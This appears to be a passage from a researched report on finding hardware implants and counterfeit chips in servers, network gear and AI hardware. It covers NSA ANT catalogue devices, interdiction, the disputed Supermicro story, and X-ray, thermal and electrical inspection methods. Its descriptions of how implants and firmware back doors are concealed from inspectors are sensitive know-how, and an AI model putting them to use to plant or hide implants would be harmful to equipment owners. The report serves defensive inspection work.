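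The image would be harder to interpret without a clean socket to compare it with. The ferrite rings and USB contacts overlap the area of interest, and an inspector might mistake the extra electronics for a legitimate network chip. Arneson's colleagues had the same difficulty with the Selectric in 1984.

A three-dimensional CT scan would remove the overlap. If the socket fills a detector 2,000 pixels wide, each voxel is about 15 micrometres across, small enough to separate the boards from the transformers and count the chips. Wires of 20 micrometres inside a package would be at the limit of resolution. The surrounding server board makes such a close scan awkward, so an inspector might have to remove the socket or use laminography. Even a perfect scan would not reveal the FPGA's function, which depends on the file loaded into it.

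**Thermal camera.** The sheets do not give FIREWALK's power consumption, but a processor, an FPGA and two gigabit network chips of that period could plausibly draw a watt. If all the heat left through the socket's surface, the temperature rise would be

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{hA}$$

where $P$ is the power, $A$ the surface area and $h$ the rate at which still air and radiation carry heat away, per unit of area and degree. With $P$ = 1 W, $A$ = 25 cm² and $h$ = 10 W/m² per degree, the rise is 40 degrees. Much of the heat would in fact flow through the pins into the board, and a server's fans would remove more, so a rise of 5 to 15 degrees seems more realistic. An ordinary socket with only its lights to power would stay close to the temperature of the board.

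Bare metal emits little infrared and reflects its surroundings, which could distort the reading, so the inspector would need to put matt tape on both sockets. A legitimate socket with a built-in network chip would also run warm and could be mistaken for an implant. It would be hard to hide FIREWALK by putting it in a sleep mode, though, because the computer's own traffic has to pass through it (unless it includes a bypass).

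An inspector with a radio receiver in a shielded room could hardly miss an implant while it was transmitting. At 1 GHz, a 10-milliwatt transmitter delivers about 6 microwatts to a simple antenna a metre away, which is more than a billion times the thermal noise in a one-megahertz channel. But FIREWALK might go silent on command, as the Soviet typewriter implants could, so the absence of a signal would prove little. Detectors that pick up harmonics from hidden electronics wouldn't help either, because every part of a server board contains electronics.

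Weaver was surprised that FIREWALK transmitted at all, because the same catalogue offered "retro-reflectors", which emit almost nothing until an operator aims a radar beam at them, then reflect the beam with the stolen data added. RAGEMASTER, a $30 version listed as operational, hides in the ferrite lump on a monitor cable and reflects the red part of the video signal. TAWDRYYARD, a beacon from the same family, runs on 20 microwatts, far too little for a thermal camera to detect on a working machine. To find RAGEMASTER, an inspector would have to open or X-ray the ferrite lump and look for a circuit where there should be only a ring and some wires.

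COTTONMOUTH-I should be the easiest of the four main implants to find by X-ray. An ordinary USB plug in 2008 contained four contacts, four wires and a metal shell, so any chip inside was suspicious even without a reference unit. But the implant arrives with a keyboard or cable, which a buyer may not think to inspect along with the server.

### Replicas from the NSA Playset

In 2014 a group of security researchers started the NSA Playset, a project to rebuild the catalogue's devices with cheap parts and publish the designs. Michael Ossmann, founder of the hardware company Great Scott Gadgets, had called on colleagues to join. The project's motto was that a tool didn't count unless a ten-year-old could use it.

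TURNIPSCHOOL, the project's counterpart to COTTONMOUTH-I, hides a short-range radio in a USB cable. SLOTSCREAMER plugs into a computer's expansion bus and reads its memory, and a set of small boards called CONGAFLOCK imitates the retro-reflectors. None of the fourteen tools the project lists is a network socket like FIREWALK.

The replicas show that outsiders could reproduce many of the functions on the sheets without a government's budget. They also make good test objects, because an inspector who X-rays them knows exactly what the image should show. They are less useful for judging how well a state could hide an implant, because their designers wanted them to be easy to build. The O.MG cable, a later commercial product that also hides a computer in a USB plug, is a more compact example.

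### Firmware implants leave nothing to X-ray

Many of the catalogue's products change a device's firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system starts, without adding any parts. The NSA's sheets for these products are much clearer about deployment than the sheets for COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK.

| Code name | Target | What it alters | Status in June 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Four models of Dell PowerEdge server | Start-up firmware on the main board | Released and deployed |
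| SWAP | Computers running Windows, Linux, FreeBSD or Solaris | Start-up firmware and a reserved area of the hard drive | Released and deployed |
| IRATEMONK | Desktops and laptops with drives from four manufacturers | Hard-drive firmware | Released and deployed |
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Firewall firmware | Widely deployed |
| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper Netscreen firewalls | The firewall's start-up process | Deployed on many targets |

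An interdiction could involve little work. A person with no technical training could install DEITYBOUNCE from a USB stick, and the altered firmware then ran each time the server started, while the operating system was still loading. IRATEMONK worked from inside the hard drive. When the computer asked for the first block of data it needed to start, the drive supplied a substitute that let the NSA's code run.

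FEEDTROUGH checked the firewall's operating system at every start. If it recognised the version, it reinstalled one or both of the NSA's software implants; otherwise it let the firewall start normally. Der Spiegel's reporters, quoted by Boing Boing (2013), explained that ANT's programs could survive when the owner erased the hard drive and installed a new operating system.

Firmware is stored in memory as patterns of electric charge or, on a hard drive, partly as patterns of magnetisation. Rewriting it does not change the chips, solder or wires, so an altered server would weigh the same as a clean one and look the same in an X-ray image. A thermal camera might in principle detect extra computing, but a few seconds of additional code at start-up would be very hard to distinguish from normal activity.

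The inspector has to read the memory instead and compare its contents with the manufacturer's file. Copying the memory through the machine itself is risky, because altered firmware could return the original version. For start-up firmware, a reader attached directly to the memory chip avoids this problem. Hard drives are more difficult to check, since they often store part of their firmware on the disks themselves.

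Firmware implants were also the cheaper choice where the target had an internet connection to carry the data out. Most had a listed price of $0, compared with $10,740 for FIREWALK. Some did not require access to the shipment. The NSA planned to install HEADWATER, a back door for Huawei routers, over the internet, so a router that passed every check on arrival could still have acquired the back door once it was in use.

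## Parts added to servers and routers before delivery

The clearest evidence that a government alters equipment on its way to buyers comes from the NSA. In a June 2010 article for an internal newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, the head of the agency's Access and Target Development department wrote that staff routinely intercept servers and routers bound for a target and redirect them to a secret location. There, employees of Tailored Access Operations, the unit that ANT supplied, install "beacon implants", which contact the agency once the equipment is in use. They then repack the equipment and send it on. The department head ranked these operations among the unit's most productive because they gave it a foothold in networks that were hard to enter.

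In one case, several months passed before a beacon called back from equipment that the NSA knew was bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. The agency then found that a mobile phone network used the same backbone and began collecting records of who called whom and from where. The delay may only have been the time Syrian engineers took to install the equipment. Still, a buyer who watched the device's traffic for its first week would probably have seen nothing odd.

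Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014 with his book *No Place to Hide*. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reproduced a photograph of staff opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. A second photograph shows what its caption calls a "load station" implanting a beacon. Neither the captions nor the text mention an added part. The word "load" suggests that staff were copying altered firmware onto the device, in which case an X-ray of the router would not have shown the change. Cisco concluded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products or how the agency installed its implants.

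Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. The company also started sending some equipment to fake addresses, according to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). This should work against an agency that picks out parcels by the name on the label, but not against one that has read the customer's emails about the order.

### Added parts in Dell and HP servers

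The ANT catalogue has better examples of added hardware. FLUXBABBITT is an implant for two Dell servers, the PowerEdge 1950 and 2950, according to iTnews' *Server vendors named in NSA spying toolkit*. It uses the board's JTAG (Joint Test Action Group) port, which lets engineers test the board and debug its processor. They can halt the processor, change the contents of its memory and start it again.

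Dell left the JTAG connector off the finished boards, so only its bare contacts remained. FLUXBABBITT attaches to these contacts and runs a program called GODSURGE, which helps keep the NSA's malware on the server. The catalogue price was $500, including installation.

Outsiders have shown that the method works. FitzPatrick and King (2015) presented their own JTAG implant, SOLDERPEEK, and its software, SAVIORBURST, in *NSA Playset*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference. They released both designs for anyone to adapt to other machines.

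A sheet from July 2008 in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* describes a similar product for an HP ProLiant server. The implant, WAGONBED, contains a two-way radio and communicates over I²C, a two-wire connection that servers use for slow jobs such as reading temperature sensors. If the owner deletes the NSA's software, operators can use a companion program, IRONCHEF, to find out why and reinstall it from a listening post. The sheet lists IRONCHEF as ready for immediate delivery and gives interdiction as the agency's method of installing the hardware and software.

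FLUXBABBITT should be much easier to find than FIREWALK, which is hidden inside a socket that the server needs anyway. An inspector would only have to open the case and compare the JTAG contacts with a photograph of a clean Dell board. But the security company LevelBlue noted in a post on detecting these devices that nobody had come forward with physical evidence of one installed in a system.

### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

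In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported a much larger operation. *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) alleged that China had used a tiny chip to get into American companies. The chip was allegedly on server boards that contractors in China made for Supermicro, a Californian company. This would be a "seeding attack", meaning tampering during manufacture rather than in transit.

Mehta and colleagues retell the story, in which Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video-compression company, and had its servers examined in 2015. The examiners found a chip that was not in the board's design. Chinese agents had supposedly bribed or threatened factory managers to add it. In X-ray images it resembled a signal-conditioning coupler, a common small component. Amazon's security team also found thinner chips embedded in the glass fibre of boards in Beijing. According to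 the story, almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple, which allegedly replaced 7,000 servers.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied all of this. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, says that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also denied it. Bloomberg stood by its 17 anonymous sources. According to *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, Prucková's case summary for a NATO-affiliated research centre, Supermicro's own audit found no malicious chips, but the company still moved its manufacturing out of China.

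Mehta and colleagues mention the denials but treat most of the story as fact. They list Supermicro's removal from Nasdaq among the events that followed the article, but the date they give is six weeks before Bloomberg published it. Their paper is more useful as a survey of how to inspect boards than as evidence about the boards in the story.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three episodes:

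- In 2010, the US Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips.
- In 2014, Intel traced a break-in to a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the FBI's warning concerns an added part, so X-rays would not have found the tampering described in the other two accounts, even if they are accurate. Tsai's blog post *The Long Hack* (2021) quotes Bloomberg's statement that its 2018 article had "captured only part of a larger chain of events". Hackett (2021) was unconvinced in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*.

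A chip like the one in the 2018 article could work. Bloomberg's sources said the chip was connected to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control a server remotely. This controller typically loads its program from a memory chip over a few tracks, and a part soldered into those tracks could alter the instructions as they passed through. The implant would need little code and no radio, because the controller already has a network connection and extensive control over the server. But its traffic would cross the owner's network, where monitoring might record it. An operation on the scale the article described should therefore have left both altered boards and suspicious traffic, and nobody has published an example of either.

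Schneier thinks the Supermicro story is plausible but untrue. He argues that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would have surfaced by now, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a back door. The photograph argument is strong because hundreds of companies used Supermicro's servers, and any of them could have X-rayed a board. It would be much weaker against a small operation. For example, the NSA catalogue that lists the FLUXBABBITT implant is probably genuine, yet nobody has published a photograph of a captured one.

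Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware-security trainer who helped build SOLDERPEEK, thinks scale is a problem for the attacker too. In SecuringHardware's *Hardware Implants*, he writes that putting malicious software on 10,000 systems is a system management problem, while malicious hardware "starts out as an HR problem". A compromised factory would avoid much of this staffing problem because its machines could place the extra part automatically. But each additional board would give somebody another chance to find the part.

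FitzPatrick points out in *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, SecuringHardware's guide for worried server owners, that the chip in Bloomberg's pictures was only representative, so inspectors had no confirmed shape or position to look for. He adds that people regularly find card skimmers and keystroke loggers, but "we've never actually seen deployed hardware backdoors in servers".

### Location trackers in AI servers

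In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, hoping to catch smugglers diverting them to China (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, The Nation Thailand, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade said they knew of it. The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, however, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

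Another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. A server is switched off during shipping, so a tracker needs its own battery, which makes it hard to shrink. Anyone who knew the server model and opened the case would have a good chance of noticing the tracker. In an X-ray image, the battery and radio would stand out even more clearly if they lay in an empty part of the case.

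The government had not officially confirmed the practice, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*. Dell said it was "not aware" of any such government initiative. Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products, which does not contradict the claim that the authorities did. Supermicro declined to comment on the government's actions, and the chip maker AMD did not respond.

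Like Bloomberg's story, the account of tracked shipments relies on anonymous sources and remains unconfirmed because the government has not commented. It is still easier to believe, because American investigators have used trackers for decades, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), and hiding one in a server requires no knowledge of its circuits. A legitimate buyer may not be able to tell a tracker from a hostile implant, though, since both are unlisted devices and may contain a radio.

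### Checking every part on the board

A manufacturer keeps several records of what a board should contain. The parts list, or bill of materials, gives the maker and part number of every component. A placement file gives each component's position and orientation, and the layout files show the copper in each layer. With all of these, an inspector can check a board without a trusted unit for comparison. Most buyers cannot get these records, though FitzPatrick notes that large customers have more leverage.

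He estimates that a server board has at least ten or so components with their own firmware, a hundred other logic chips and a thousand passive parts, such as resistors and capacitors. His procedure starts with an inventory of all these parts. The inspector asks the vendor about any unexpected module or loose repair wire, and analyses anything the vendor cannot explain.

An inspector who finds an extra chip first reads its markings and measures the signals going in and out while the server runs. The inspector then removes the chip, copies any firmware, opens the package and photographs the die. Finally, the inspector compares the die with one from an identical part known to be good.

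After that, the inspector X-rays the whole board and gives the same treatment to any component that looks wrong. FitzPatrick then wants the remaining components analysed, including the resistors. He starts with those on slow serial connections, which makes sense because WAGONBED used one. Unmarked components come next, then the larger and more active ones, and finally the passive parts, perhaps in batches.

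Taking a board apart to inspect every component costs at least $100,000 and perhaps $1 million or more, though $100,000 is only about $90 for each of 1,110 components. The process destroys the board, and the inspector learns little about the others in the shipment. If one server in a thousand has an implant and the inspector takes three apart, the chance of finding an implant is 0.3%. A buyer who wants to check every server needs methods that leave the boards intact.

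### Photographing the surface

Factories already use automated optical inspection on many of their boards. A camera takes detailed images under controlled lighting, and software checks that each component is present and the right way round. Mehta and colleagues argued in 2020 that inspectors needed new visual techniques for security, and surveyed imaging methods and algorithms that could meet that need.

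*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* (Weiss, 2025) describes a more recent system. Weiss works for a vendor, which is a reason for some caution about the results. One neural network finds the components and a second outlines their bodies and solder pads. The software compares these outlines with a model of normal variation, which it learns from 20 to 100 reference boards. A third network sorts the differences into types, such as components that are missing, added, rotated or "piggybacked" (soldered on top of another component).

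Weiss tested the component finder on new boards and on scrap. Recall is the share of real components that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The last two columns apply these rates to a board with 1,000 components.

| Board | Precision | Recall | Components missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.96 | 0.96 | 40 | 40 |
| Scrap, cleaned | 0.89 | 0.96 | 40 | about 120 |
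| Scrap, dirty | 0.78 | 0.89 | 110 | about 250 |

For the complete system, Weiss claims more than 99.3% accuracy at detecting anomalies, with false alarms below 0.5% and misses below 1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a component finder that fails to detect 4% of the parts on a new board, unless later stages recover most of them. Weiss does not say how many altered boards the test included.

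Accuracy is a poor measure of how well software detects implants. On a board with 1,110 components, one of them an implant, software that labeled every component normal would be 99.9% accurate but miss the implant.

The false alarm rate matters more to a large buyer, and Weiss does not say whether it applies to components or to whole boards. If it applies to components, a rate of 0.5% would produce five or six false alarms on every board. If it applies to boards, a buyer of 10,000 servers would have to investigate about 50 clean ones to find a single altered one. A careful buyer might be able to afford that, but only if the inspector can resolve each alarm without taking the board apart.

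Image resolution could also be a problem. Weiss reduced the images to 640 by 640 pixels for the component finder. If one such image covered a board 30 cm wide, each pixel would span nearly half a millimetre, and the smallest resistors would not be visible. The system would have to process the board in smaller sections to find an implant of that size.

### X-raying the joints and the inner layers

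A camera cannot show solder balls under a chip or anything between a circuit board's layers. According to Hackaday's *Malicious component found on server motherboards supplied to numerous companies* (2018), an inspector would need an X-ray to find the embedded chips described in Bloomberg's story.

The inspector can start with a radiograph of the whole board, taken in sections. Software aligns the image with that of a reference board and subtracts one from the other. Copper tracks that match cancel out, while an extra component remains. The alignment must be accurate to a fraction of a track's width, or every track will leave a false edge.

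If an embedded chip has solder joints 0.05 mm thick, each joint removes about 10% of an 80 keV X-ray beam, roughly as much as five layers of copper foil. Without a reference image, an inspector could easily mistake a joint for a place where several tracks cross. Subtracting a reference image should make the joint visible, unless ordinary variation in the solder elsewhere on the board hides it.

CT can separate the board's layers, but a beam running along the board's width may have to cross 30 cm of continuous copper, which almost no 80 keV photons get through. A laboratory can use laminography instead, or it can cut out a suspicious area and scan that with ordinary CT, though cutting destroys the board.

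The copper layers in a circuit board are often only 0.1 or 0.2 mm apart, so the inspector needs voxels of about 0.03 mm. At that size, a detector 2,000 pixels wide covers 6 cm at a time. A board 30 cm square would take 25 scans, or more, because the scans must overlap to be joined.

The inspector can then compare each copper layer with its layout file. An embedded chip normally needs power, ground and at least one signal, so the board should contain several metal connections that are not in the file. The file must come from the original designer. In Bloomberg's account, agents had the factories change the board's design, so a factory's copy of the file might already include the extra chip.

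### Honest differences and convincing packages

Most differences between a board and its documents have innocent causes, such as a change of capacitor supplier. Engineers also correct mistakes, sometimes by soldering a wire across a finished board, and nobody updates the documents. FitzPatrick advises inspectors to rule out such causes and then consider ordinary fraud before suspecting an attack. He says that nearly every published picture of a "hardware implant" shows a device for bypassing checks against counterfeits.

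Weiss's own case studies fit this pattern. In one, a supplier had mislabelled a component, so the factory's records listed it as made by Panasonic, but the images showed that it came from Vishay. In others, a microcontroller and a crystal oscillator came from unapproved makers but had the right electrical specifications. The system also found a wire added between two points on a finished board. Weiss suggests that it was probably there to override the circuit or open a back door, but a repair seems at least as likely.

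Weiss also cites a May 2025 Reuters report about undocumented wireless modules in Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels for the grid. An undocumented module is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether someone wanted covert access or a manufacturer failed to document a feature.

Attackers can hide an implant among legitimate part substitutions. An inspector who has already accepted twenty substitute parts may also accept an implant that looks like a substitute capacitor. Asking the vendor helps only if the vendor knows what its subcontractors fitted. A buyer can reduce the problem by requiring the vendor to record every substitution by serial number before the boards leave the factory. Any unrecorded difference then deserves attention, although a corrupt factory could falsify the record.

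Checking a board against its parts list won't reveal an implant inside a genuine-looking package, because the number of components and their markings are correct. How well X-rays work depends on the component. A ceramic capacitor is a stack of thin metal plates, so a chip and wires inside one would look very odd. A memory chip is much harder to judge, because many genuine ones contain several stacked dies, and manufacturers sometimes change the arrangement without changing the part number. An extra die could pass for a normal revision unless the inspector has a trusted chip of the same version for comparison. If the X-rays leave any doubt, the inspector has to remove the chip and open it.

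## Counterfeit chips in military and network equipment

Buyers find counterfeit chips far more often than implants. In March 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating how many were getting into weapons. Companies in the defence supply chain had recorded about 1,800 suspected cases in 2009 and 2010. According to Defense Daily, the committee estimated that these cases involved more than a million parts, and its staff looked into more than 100 of them. The committee published the results in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*.

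More than 70% of the parts the staff traced came from China, which refused to give the staff visas. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee press release, the US Air Force blamed one dealer, Hong Dark Electronic Trade of Shenzhen, for about 84,000 suspect parts.

### Used chips in military aircraft

Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the C-27J transport aircraft, the SH-60B helicopter, the P-8A patrol aircraft and the THAAD missile interceptor among the affected systems. At a hearing in November 2011, Senator Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, explained how some of these cases came to light. The hearing was published in 2012 as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense*.

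L-3, an American contractor, made cockpit displays for the C-27J. In 2010 it noticed that the failure rate of one video memory chip had risen from 8.5% to 27%. A laboratory examined the chips and concluded that they were probably used Samsung parts with new markings. Hong Dark had supplied them through an American distributor. By then L-3 had installed chips from the same lot in hundreds of displays, which could lose data or go blank if the memory failed.

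The P-8A case began in late 2009, when an ice detector failed on a test aircraft. Engineers at BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that a chip had fallen out of its socket. A seller had passed it off as a new programmable chip from Xilinx, but it was worn, and somebody had sanded and re-marked it. Xilinx warned that nobody could predict how long such a chip would last.

Neither company caught the fakes on arrival. Probably nobody would have examined the chips if they had worked for ten years, so the 1,800 cases may be a small part of the total. But some of the suspected fakes may have been genuine chips with odd markings.

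The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tested the market for the committee. Its staff set up a fictitious company and ordered 16 parts online. Seven orders were for rare or obsolete parts, five specified production dates after the manufacturer had stopped making the part, and four used part numbers that the GAO had invented. Sellers in China filled all 16 orders. A laboratory classified the 12 parts with real part numbers as suspected counterfeits, and the other four could not have been genuine. The GAO had chosen orders that would attract counterfeiters, so the result doesn't measure how common counterfeits are in ordinary purchases.

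### The signs of each kind of counterfeit

Many counterfeits start as scrap. Levin described how discarded electronics from the United States and elsewhere reach Chinese cities such as Shantou, where workers take the boards apart by hand, wash the chips in rivers and dry them on the pavement. Forgers then sand off the old markings and coat the top of the package to hide the scratches, a process the trade calls blacktopping. They then print a new part number and date.

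Each step of the counterfeiting process can leave traces. Sanding makes fine parallel scratches and can wear away the small round dimples that the mould leaves in a plastic package, while a thick coating may partly fill them. The pins may carry old solder, or a fresh coat of tin over scratches from a previous socket. Rough heating can separate the plastic from the die, and static electricity from careless handling can damage the circuit without leaving a visible mark.

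X-rays show what is inside the package. In many chips the die sits on a lead frame, a thin piece of metal whose outer ends form the pins. Bond wires connect the die to the frame. Silicon is nearly invisible at common X-ray energies, so an inspector usually judges the size and position of the die from where the bond wires end and from the glue beneath the die, which often contains silver.

How clearly a chip's wires show up in an X-ray depends heavily on their metal. Based on Hubbell and Seltzer's tables, a wire 0.025 mm thick absorbs about 10% of an 80 keV beam if it is gold, 1.7% if it is copper and 0.1% if it is aluminium. Laboratories use lower energies for small chips, which improves the contrast, but aluminium wires can still be so hard to see that an inspector could think the chip has none. Many manufacturers have also switched from gold to copper to save money, so a chip whose wires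 differ from those in an older reference unit may still be genuine.

Guin and colleagues' survey of counterfeit circuits lists seven kinds, including chips with forged paperwork and maliciously altered chips. The table covers the other five, with empty packages and wrong dies on a separate row.

| Kind | Signs on the outside | Signs under X-ray | Most useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Old solder, scratched or re-tinned pins, sanded top | Often none; sometimes a broken wire | Electrical and ageing tests |
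| Relabelled | Sanding marks, fresh coating, impossible date | None if only the grade is false; otherwise a different die, lead frame or wire pattern | Solvent test, then opening the package |
| Empty package or wrong die | Often none | Missing die, wrong die size, missing wires | Opening the package |
| Cloned | Small differences in moulding or lettering | Different wires or lead frame, unless the forger copied them too | Microscopy of the die |
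| Factory reject | Often none | Usually none | Electrical test over the full temperature range |
| Overproduced, meaning extra chips that a factory sold without permission | None | None | Purchase records |

Radiography is therefore excellent at detecting empty packages but poor at detecting factory rejects. The difficulty of detecting a relabelled chip can be anywhere between these two. If a forger relabels a commercial chip as the military version, which the manufacturer guarantees over a wider temperature range, the die inside may be exactly the one the inspector expects to see.

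### How to tell that a chip has aged

A recycled chip can have the right die, wires and lead frame because the original manufacturer made it. If the forger removed it from the board carefully, its radiograph will match the reference unit's. Use changes the transistors by trapping electric charge and breaking chemical bonds, but an ordinary X-ray image cannot show these changes.

The main effect is that the transistors need a higher voltage to switch on. A common approximation for this increase is

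$$\Delta V = A\,t^{n}$$

where $t$ is the time in use, $A$ depends on temperature and supply voltage, and $n$ is often about 1/6. Five years is 60 months, and the sixth root of 60 is about 2, so half of the five-year change has already happened after one month. This helps the inspector because even a fairly short working life leaves a mark.

A higher switching voltage makes the circuit slower. For a small change, the fractional increase in delay is roughly

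$$\frac{\Delta d}{d} \approx \frac{\alpha\,\Delta V}{V - V_t}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_t$ the original switching voltage and $\alpha$ a constant between 1 and 2. With a 1-volt supply, a switching voltage of 0.35 volts, $\alpha$ = 1.3 and an increase of 0.05 volts after five years, the circuit slows by about 10%. After one month it would have slowed by about 5%.

Two new chips of the same type can easily differ in speed by 10%, so one speed measurement cannot identify a used chip. A designer can address this by including two identical test circuits on the die, though most chips on the market don't have them. One circuit runs whenever the chip is on, and the other runs only during inspection. They start out at nearly the same speed, so a later difference indicates use.

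An inspector can also combine many electrical measurements to detect counterfeit chips. Huang, Carulli and Makris (2012), in *Parametric Counterfeit IC Detection via Support Vector Machines*, trained software on measurements from new chips only, so that it would flag any chip outside the normal pattern. They tested it with data from chips that a manufacturer had aged deliberately. The method needs no examples of counterfeits, but it needs trusted new chips of the same type, which may no longer exist if the part went out of production long ago. Buyers are also most likely to turn to unknown dealers when they need obsolete parts.

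### The tests in AS6171

In 2016, SAE International, which writes engineering standards for aircraft and vehicles, published AS6171, a set of test methods for suspect parts. The laboratory first scores the risk based on the supplier, the part and the consequences of a failure. The score places the job in one of five tiers, from very low to critical, and higher tiers require more tests. Laboratories usually begin with nondestructive tests so that they can run several on the same samples before destroying any.

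| Step | What the laboratory looks for | Effect on the part |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and general visual check | Wrong dates, mixed markings, damaged packing | None |
| Detailed inspection under a microscope | Sanding, coating, old solder | None |
| Solvents and scraping | Markings that dissolve, a hidden layer beneath the coating | Spoils the sample |
| X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements from the X-rays they emit | The wrong metal on the pins | None |
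| Radiography | Missing or wrong die, wires or lead frame | None for most parts |
| Acoustic microscopy, which uses ultrasound in water | Cracks, separated layers, traces of old markings | None if the laboratory dries the part properly |
| Electrical tests | Wrong function, slow speed, high leakage, failures when hot or cold | None, though long tests in heat use up some of the part's life |
| Opening the package, usually with acid | The manufacturer's name and part number on the die | Destroys the part |
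| Thermogravimetric analysis, which weighs plastic while heating it | The wrong packaging material | Destroys the sample |
| Design recovery | Differences in the circuit itself | Destroys the part |

The standard also covers Raman and infrared spectroscopy, which use light to identify materials and generally leave the part intact. X-rays can disturb the stored charge in some memory chips, so laboratories limit the dose for those chips.

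Opening the package can quickly reveal a relabelled chip because manufacturers often print their logo and a design number on the die. A forger can relabel the plastic package in minutes but can't change the die markings without ruining the chip. Opening the package is much less useful for detecting a recycled chip, since its die has the correct markings.

Results from destructive tests apply to the unopened chips only if the lot is uniform, and a dealer can mix genuine chips with fakes. A buyer can run the nondestructive tests on every chip, but each chip tested adds to the cost. Passing most of the tests is also weak evidence against a hardware Trojan, because an altered chip may have a genuine package, pins and wires, and only design recovery compares the circuits in detail.

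### Software that sorts X-ray images

Several groups have tried to automate the inspection of radiographs. In *Real-time Automated Counterfeit Integrated Circuit Detection Using X-ray Microscopy*, Mahmood and colleagues (2015) took X-ray images of authentic and counterfeit chips. Their software compared each pixel with its neighbours to describe the local texture, then reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of numbers. They trained two classifiers, a support vector machine and a neural network, on these numbers.

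The method separated the authentic samples from the counterfeits with 100% accuracy, but the strength of this result depends on how many different chips were tested. If software examines $N$ genuine chips without a false alarm, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. For 50 chips that is 6%, or 600 false alarms in a lot of 10,000 genuine chips. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 genuine chips, with multiple images of the same chip counted only once.

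The software's results also depend on the counterfeits used to train it. It can learn to recognise those with a different die or lead frame, but it would have little to learn from a carefully recycled chip. An overall detection rate for counterfeits therefore means little without a breakdown by type.

### Onur Aksoy and the fake Cisco equipment

Forgers can also counterfeit a whole machine. From 2013 to 2022, Onur Aksoy, a businessman in Miami, sold tens of thousands of fake Cisco devices with an estimated retail value of more than $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy*. He used at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts, according to the department's sentencing release. Some of the equipment ended up in support platforms for American fighter jets, according to the inspector general of the General Services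 Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency.

Most of the devices were real Cisco products, but older and cheaper ones than the labels claimed. ITPro's *CEO faces $15 million bill and prison time for counterfeit Cisco hardware* quotes prosecutors as saying earlier owners had sold or discarded some of them. Counterfeiters in China modified the devices to look like newer models, often adding pirated software and poor-quality parts. Some of these parts bypassed Cisco's checks for genuine hardware and valid software licences. Aksoy's suppliers also provided convincing labels, boxes and manuals.

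He kept importing fake Cisco devices for years after they were first detected. Between 2014 and 2022, American customs officers seized about 180 shipments of them on their way to his companies. His suppliers split the goods into smaller parcels to attract less attention. Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that he stop, and he answered at least two of them with forged documents. Customers also complained because the devices often failed. In July 2021, agents searched his warehouse and seized another 1,156 devices.

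Aksoy pleaded guilty in June 2023, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. He also had to pay $100 million in restitution to Cisco, according to CRN's *Cisco Fraudster Must Pay $100M, Serve Jail Time*.

Dmitry Janushkevich of the security company F-Secure showed in 2020 how parts that defeat Cisco's checks can work. He took apart two fake Cisco switches, with no known link to Aksoy, that had stopped working after a software update. In one, somebody had added a small circuit that intercepted signals from a memory chip during start-up and replaced a few bytes, so the switch would run software it should have rejected. In the other, the forgers had built the same bypass into the board.

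Janushkevich found no back door and concluded that the forgers had only wanted the switches to work. But their added circuit works much like the chip described in Bloomberg's Supermicro story. An inspector who saw it in an X-ray image would have good reason to suspect a spying implant, and could learn its purpose only by reading the bytes it replaces.

### Fake and relabelled AI hardware

High prices for AI chips and memory give forgers a reason to copy them. Most of the fakes that buyers have shown in public are consumer graphics cards. Repairers have opened cards sold as Nvidia's RTX 4090 and found an older processor with a re-engraved label, or no processor at all. The RTX 4090's die covers about 608 mm² and the largest die of the previous generation about 628 mm², a difference of only 3%, so an inspector judging by size alone could easily miss the swap. Switching the card on and measuring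 its speed is a much better test.

Data-centre chips are harder to judge from an X-ray image because they contain many dies. Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 has positions for six memory stacks but uses only five, with a blank block in the sixth. An inspector without a reference unit might take the chip for a fake. Replacing a working stack with a blank would be very risky for a forger, though, because the owner would notice the missing memory the first time they ran the chip.

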